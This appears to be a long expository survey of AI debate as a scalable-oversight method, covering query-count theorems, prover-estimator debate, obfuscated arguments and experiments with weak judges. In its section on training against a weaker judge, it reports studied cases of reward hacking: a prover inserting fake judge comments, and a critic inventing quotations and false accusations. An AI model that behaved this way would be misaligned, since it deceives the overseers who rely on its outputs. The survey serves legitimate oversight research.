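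In a larger circuit, Alice and Bob continue in this way from the output down to a single input bit. The judge reads one bit for each level and then the input itself, so the number of queries is the circuit's depth plus one. This works well for shallow circuits. A circuit with a million gates could be 1,000 levels deep, though, and would then take 1,001 queries. (The method also needs gates to be AND or OR. Someone who claims that two bits are equal can't prove it by pointing to one of them.)

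### Cross-examination

Cross-examination makes the number of queries depend on the number of gates instead of the depth. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob either names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or points out that Alice's own output is 1. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob names, then that gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the number of queries is therefore at most

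log₂ s + 3.

A circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, takes 20 + 3 = 23 queries. If the right answer is 1, Alice cannot write down a consistent set of values that ends in 0, because correct steps from the actual input lead to 1. She must therefore make a false step somewhere, and Bob can name it. If the right answer is 0, Alice writes down the true values and there is no false step for Bob to name.

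Twenty of the 23 bits give the address the judge should check, and the other three are the only part of Alice's million-bit calculation that the judge sees. A circuit a thousand times larger takes only ten more queries, all for the longer address.

No debate can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. Each query has two possible answers, so a judge who makes ℓ queries can look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates. Every input bit must be among these positions, because a bit the judge could never look at cannot affect who wins. If the input has n bits, ℓ must therefore exceed log₂ n.

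In a debate over whether a string of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones, the judge needs at least 21 queries because changing any bit changes the answer. A circuit with 2²⁰ − 1 gates can compute the answer, so 23 queries are enough.

Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of queries needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries, or 17 in this example. This is consistent with the constant number of bits that Condon and colleagues found, because their total excludes what the judge reads of the input.

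### What a logarithmic number of queries can settle

The paper's main theorem is that the number of queries grows only in proportion to log n for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory if it is also given an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

The proof that every problem in this class needs so few queries starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. A circuit of polynomial size can carry out that judge's computation. At the end of the debate, Alice also writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, and Bob points to an error at one gate. A new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's computation takes a billion gates, the new judge makes 33 queries. Repeating this construction on the new judge gains nothing, because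 a circuit for the new judge's computation can be about as large as the original circuit.

In the other direction, suppose the judge makes at most a·log₂ n queries for some fixed a. Across all possible sequences of answers, the judge can then look at fewer than nᵃ positions. The debaters can skip any round in which the judge never looks at either message, because the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary reply and carry on from there. That leaves a debate of polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can list what the judge does after each sequence of answers. With that table as advice, a computer with polynomial memory can play through every possible debate and determine who wins.

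For a million-bit input, the lower bound is around 20 queries, and the upper bound depends on the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that around 20 queries are enough whatever the problem's computational complexity. If the original judge's work takes n³ gates, cross-examination uses 63 queries for a million bits. For most yes-or-no functions of a million bits, the judge would need nearly a million queries, because there are far more functions than short debates can cover. Those functions have no short description and so rarely matter in practice, but for a hard problem 63 queries is more realistic than 20.

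### The link with circuit size

Cross-examination also connects debate to the long-standing question of how many gates a circuit needs to solve a given problem. A problem with a circuit of s gates needs at most log₂ s + 3 queries, so if some problem needed at least log₂ n + 6 queries, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates. *Debate is efficient with your time* describes such a result for a problem in P or NP as a breakthrough, because the best known lower bound for an explicit problem was about 5n gates.

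That description was fair when the work appeared. The 5n bound applies to circuits without gates that test whether two bits differ. For circuits with every kind of two-input gate, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports a record of 3.1n, recently improved to 3.5n. In April, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) noted that nobody could name a problem in NP that needs even 10n gates.

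A theorem in Zhou (2026), *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, has since broken the record. It shows that some problem in P needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η greater than zero, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, including 8n. Zhou credits the result to Weis, who derived it from OpenAI's work on a different kind of network. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports a computer-checked proof that carries OpenAI's bound over to ordinary circuits. The proof gives no value for η, so it doesn't show how long the input must be before the bound exceeds 8n.

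A lower bound of log₂ n + 6 queries would therefore no longer set a record for long inputs. Setting one would require replacing the 6 with a term that grows faster than η log₂ log₂ n.

The new circuit bound does not make debate harder. It is based on the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. Suppose the list has 1,024 entries of 20 bits each, or 20,480 bits in all. Bob, who claims that two entries are the same, names them in 20 bits. Alice, who says the two entries differ, names a position where they do in 5 bits. The judge reads those 25 bits and then each entry's bit at that position, for a total of 27 queries.

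### Limiting the debaters' work

These results allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and honesty can then require a great deal of it. In the debate about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice starts by stating what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ of them. Working that out at a billion steps per second would take her about 20 trillion years, while a liar can write down any 1,000 bits immediately.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The definition also includes the number of times the judge consults human judgement, which is modelled as a black box that answers yes or no. Ideally, this number stays constant as the problem grows.

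Their first theorem covers any computation that takes T steps and S bits of memory and may consult human judgement. Up to constant factors, each debater needs T log T steps and the judge needs S log T, with a constant number of calls to human judgement. For a billion steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the judge needs about 30,000 steps and each debater about 30 billion, which is 30 times as many as solving the problem would take.

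The motivating example is a legal contract drafted by an AI model, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose the contract has 5,000 sentences, and one debater claims the client would accept each of them. The other points to a sentence it says the client would reject, and the client reads that one. The debaters have to predict the client's judgment of all the others.

In the debate, the client's answer about one sentence conveys at most one bit of information about what the client wants. The rest comes from what the debaters already know about human judgement from pre-training and earlier debates.

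Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the theorem to people who do not always give the same answer, as long as each answer is an independent draw with fixed probabilities. They checked the main result of this part in the proof assistant Lean. Another version lets a model propose its own solution, such as a plan, and then argue for it. If a person could confirm the plan by examining a very long argument, the debate needs only a constant number of human judgements. After training, the debate continues without people, and users trust the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw.

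### What the theorems assume

The query-counting theorems assume that the judge never misreads a bit. One wrong bit in the address sends the judge to a different gate, which may be correct. If the judge misread each bit independently 1% of the time, all 23 readings would be right in only 79% of debates. The 2023 theorems allow human answers to vary at random, but they take human judgement as the standard, so they do not correct misconceptions. If the client wrongly believes that a clause is harmless, the theory counts the debater who predicts that belief as honest.

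The question also needs a definite answer before the debate begins. In the circuit debates, everyone knows the circuit, and it has exactly one correct output for each input. The question "Will this plan leave the traveller on the island in November?" can come close to meeting this condition. "Is this a good holiday?" does so only if someone has already worked out how the answer depends on smaller judgements, and if those judgements don't change with the order in which the debaters raise them. If the circuit misrepresents how the answer depends on those judgements, it will lead to the wrong verdict even when both debaters play perfectly.

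Finally, one of the debaters has to be able to find the flaw and want to point it out. Two copies of a model that share a false belief may both miss the flaw. Even a willing debater may fail if the flaw is much harder to find than to check. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, and Bob knows from a quick test that she is wrong. If the judge accepts only a factor as evidence, Bob may be unable to find one, even though the judge could check it with a single division. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring Alice to set out a computation that Bob can follow step by step. It therefore does not cover obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw exists but neither debater can locate it.

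## Debate when the judge makes mistakes

In the debate about the contract, the client reads one of the 5,000 sentences, and the verdict depends entirely on that reading. If the client misjudges the sentence, the dishonest debater wins. A client who misjudges one sentence in five therefore gives the wrong verdict in one debate out of five.

Having the client judge the sentence several times and taking the majority verdict reduces only independent errors. Five independent judgements would cut the client's error rate from 20% to 5.8%, and eleven would cut it to 1.2%. But a client who does not know that "best endeavours" has a legal meaning will misread the clause the same way every time, so the rate stays at 20%.

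Debaters can also seek out errors that the judge makes consistently. Suppose the client is always wrong about a fixed, random 1% of sentences and always right about the rest. If a dishonest drafter knows which sentences the client gets wrong and has 100 possible ways to word a harmful clause, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get past the client. With 500 ways, the chance is over 99%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

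Irving suggests a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors. With ε at 1%, she could show that most of the contract's sentences are acceptable if 60% of them are, but never that all of them are, because Bob would need to overrule only one answer.

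The remedy also depends on which questions count towards the total. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually encounter but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. A commenter on the post raised the related problem that the questions relevant to one topic may be such a small share of all questions that Bob can overrule every one of them.

### Flaws that nobody can find

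Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error.

The dishonest debater makes a series of natural-sounding supporting claims, each of which has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. With ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is only 1 in 1,024, and the false ones make it easy to defend a false answer. The debater does not know which claims are false, so questioning the debater will not reveal them.

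The honest debater can say that a long argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Almost every step the judge checks will be right in either case. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, locating the flaw takes 20 bits. In cross-examination, Bob supplied those bits. If Bob has to guess which half contains the flaw at each stage, he reaches it once in about a million debates. A judge who checks 100 random steps instead will find it once in 10,000 debates.

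Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong. They thought many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, but it requires Alice to write out her whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

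### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate has these steps:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
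2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the original claim. Alice gains if the figure has moved in the direction she named and loses if it has moved the other way.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
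6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

In the earlier case, Alice falsely claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, and Bob cannot find a factor. She splits the possible sizes of its smallest factor into ten ranges and makes a subclaim for each, that the smallest factor is not in that range. Bob replies that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, although Alice's overall claim is certainly false.

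Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a subclaim that is true. Bob's 90% is then off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find.

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. An Alice who knows the right answer to every subclaim can earn an average of at least

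1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as desired if Bob has enough computing power. An Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest Alice can count on.

Bob's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², apart from smaller factors, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so the method is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few subclaims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting him against the true answers, which nobody has in practice.

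### Arguments that can survive small errors

A claim is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the claim itself with probability at most ρε. Suppose eight out of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it. If two chosen at random are wrong, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4 and the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. The claim that twelve studies are all sound has a ρ of 12, because one bad study makes it false.

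A claim with q subclaims has a ρ of at most q, because the claim can change only if at least one subclaim does. When ρ equals q, the protocol gives little advantage over choosing subclaims at random. Splitting the claim into smaller steps does not avoid this. If Alice defends all 5,000 sentences of the contract by repeatedly dividing them in half, ρ is 2 at each of 13 levels, and her guaranteed average reward is only 1/16,384. Such a small difference would be hard to detect in training.

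If Alice knows only unstable arguments, the theorem still limits what she can gain by lying. But an honest Alice may also lose, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. The overseer will then reject some true answers, even when both debaters know they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is right when the overseer rejects a claim that a plan is safe, but not when it rejects a claim that a plan is dangerous.

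The original 2025 theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Even a stable argument can fail if its parts are likely to be wrong together. If all twelve drug studies used the same faulty test, their number would make the evidence look stronger than it is. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, one reason debate may not work is that there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

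In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, and a stronger model judged the final subclaims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

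Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. But with such small models and short runs, a lack of ability could explain it just as well. The experiment also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it is weak evidence about whether the protocol solves that problem.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on claims about little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. The judges were at a disadvantage because they lacked expertise or ability, not because any text was hidden from them. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether right or wrong.

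| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

The human judges improved significantly, but they started below chance because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The AI judges probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could help them less.

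The same study tried panels of judges. When people voted after the debate, with confident votes weighted more heavily, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could easily be chance. By design, half of these AI panels had a mistaken majority, so adding judges could not help much unless the debate changed some judges' answers.

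Debate can also improve the labels that a weak judge supplies for training a stronger model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a copy of that model criticise it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was again consultancy, but here the adviser defended its own answer. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, a score that weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

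| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Change from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
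| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. Further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond the first criticism.

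Debate can help more easily when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues report that Khan and others (2024) found gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and others (2024) found weak gains or none when the judge could see everything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser helped them more than debate did when the adviser was right, but misled them badly when it was wrong.

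Human judges may also owe some earlier successes to what they already knew. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They conclude that the people involved probably had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Training against a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the judge's verdicts as the training reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own.

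| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the correct answers. It also prevented a later decline in Alice's accuracy. Without Bob, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her rewards kept rising. She had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Each reward was the average of eight verdicts, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones, so Alice could still exploit those.

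Bob could exploit the judge too. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited his criticisms to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge.

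### Oversight across a growing gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also had a rating for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. On questions from the TruthfulQA test, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. A gap in general ability therefore mattered less in debate than in games where stronger models were also better at evading oversight.

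Engels and colleagues then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
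| Finding a secret saboteur among the players (Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. Debate's lead is also less impressive given that a judge choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time.

### Information and persuasion

These experiments mostly measure whether the truth is more persuasive than a falsehood. None of them tests the theorems about how few bits a judge needs to read, because those theorems assume a structured transcript and debaters who play perfectly, whereas these judges read whole arguments by imperfect debaters.

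Experiments that hide the text from the judge come closer to measuring information. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge sees only the debate, so it can learn about the text only from the debaters. The paper measures a debater's persuasiveness by how often it beats other debaters, and measures the judge's accuracy separately, in debates between two copies of the same debater. A debater could therefore become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

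In the study by Elasky and colleagues, most of the extra information seems to have come from the critic. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so accepting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. A judge becomes useful when the critic might mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win. Kenton's trained Bob made things up, which suggests that such training matters.

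Verdicts can also become more accurate without carrying more information. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the human verdicts in Carro's experiment carried at most about 0.022 bits before the debate, when they were usually wrong, and 0.017 bits afterwards. The change could still matter a great deal for training, because J, the measure Rad and colleagues used for noisy rewards, rises from −0.17, which favours wrong answers, to +0.15, which favours right ones.
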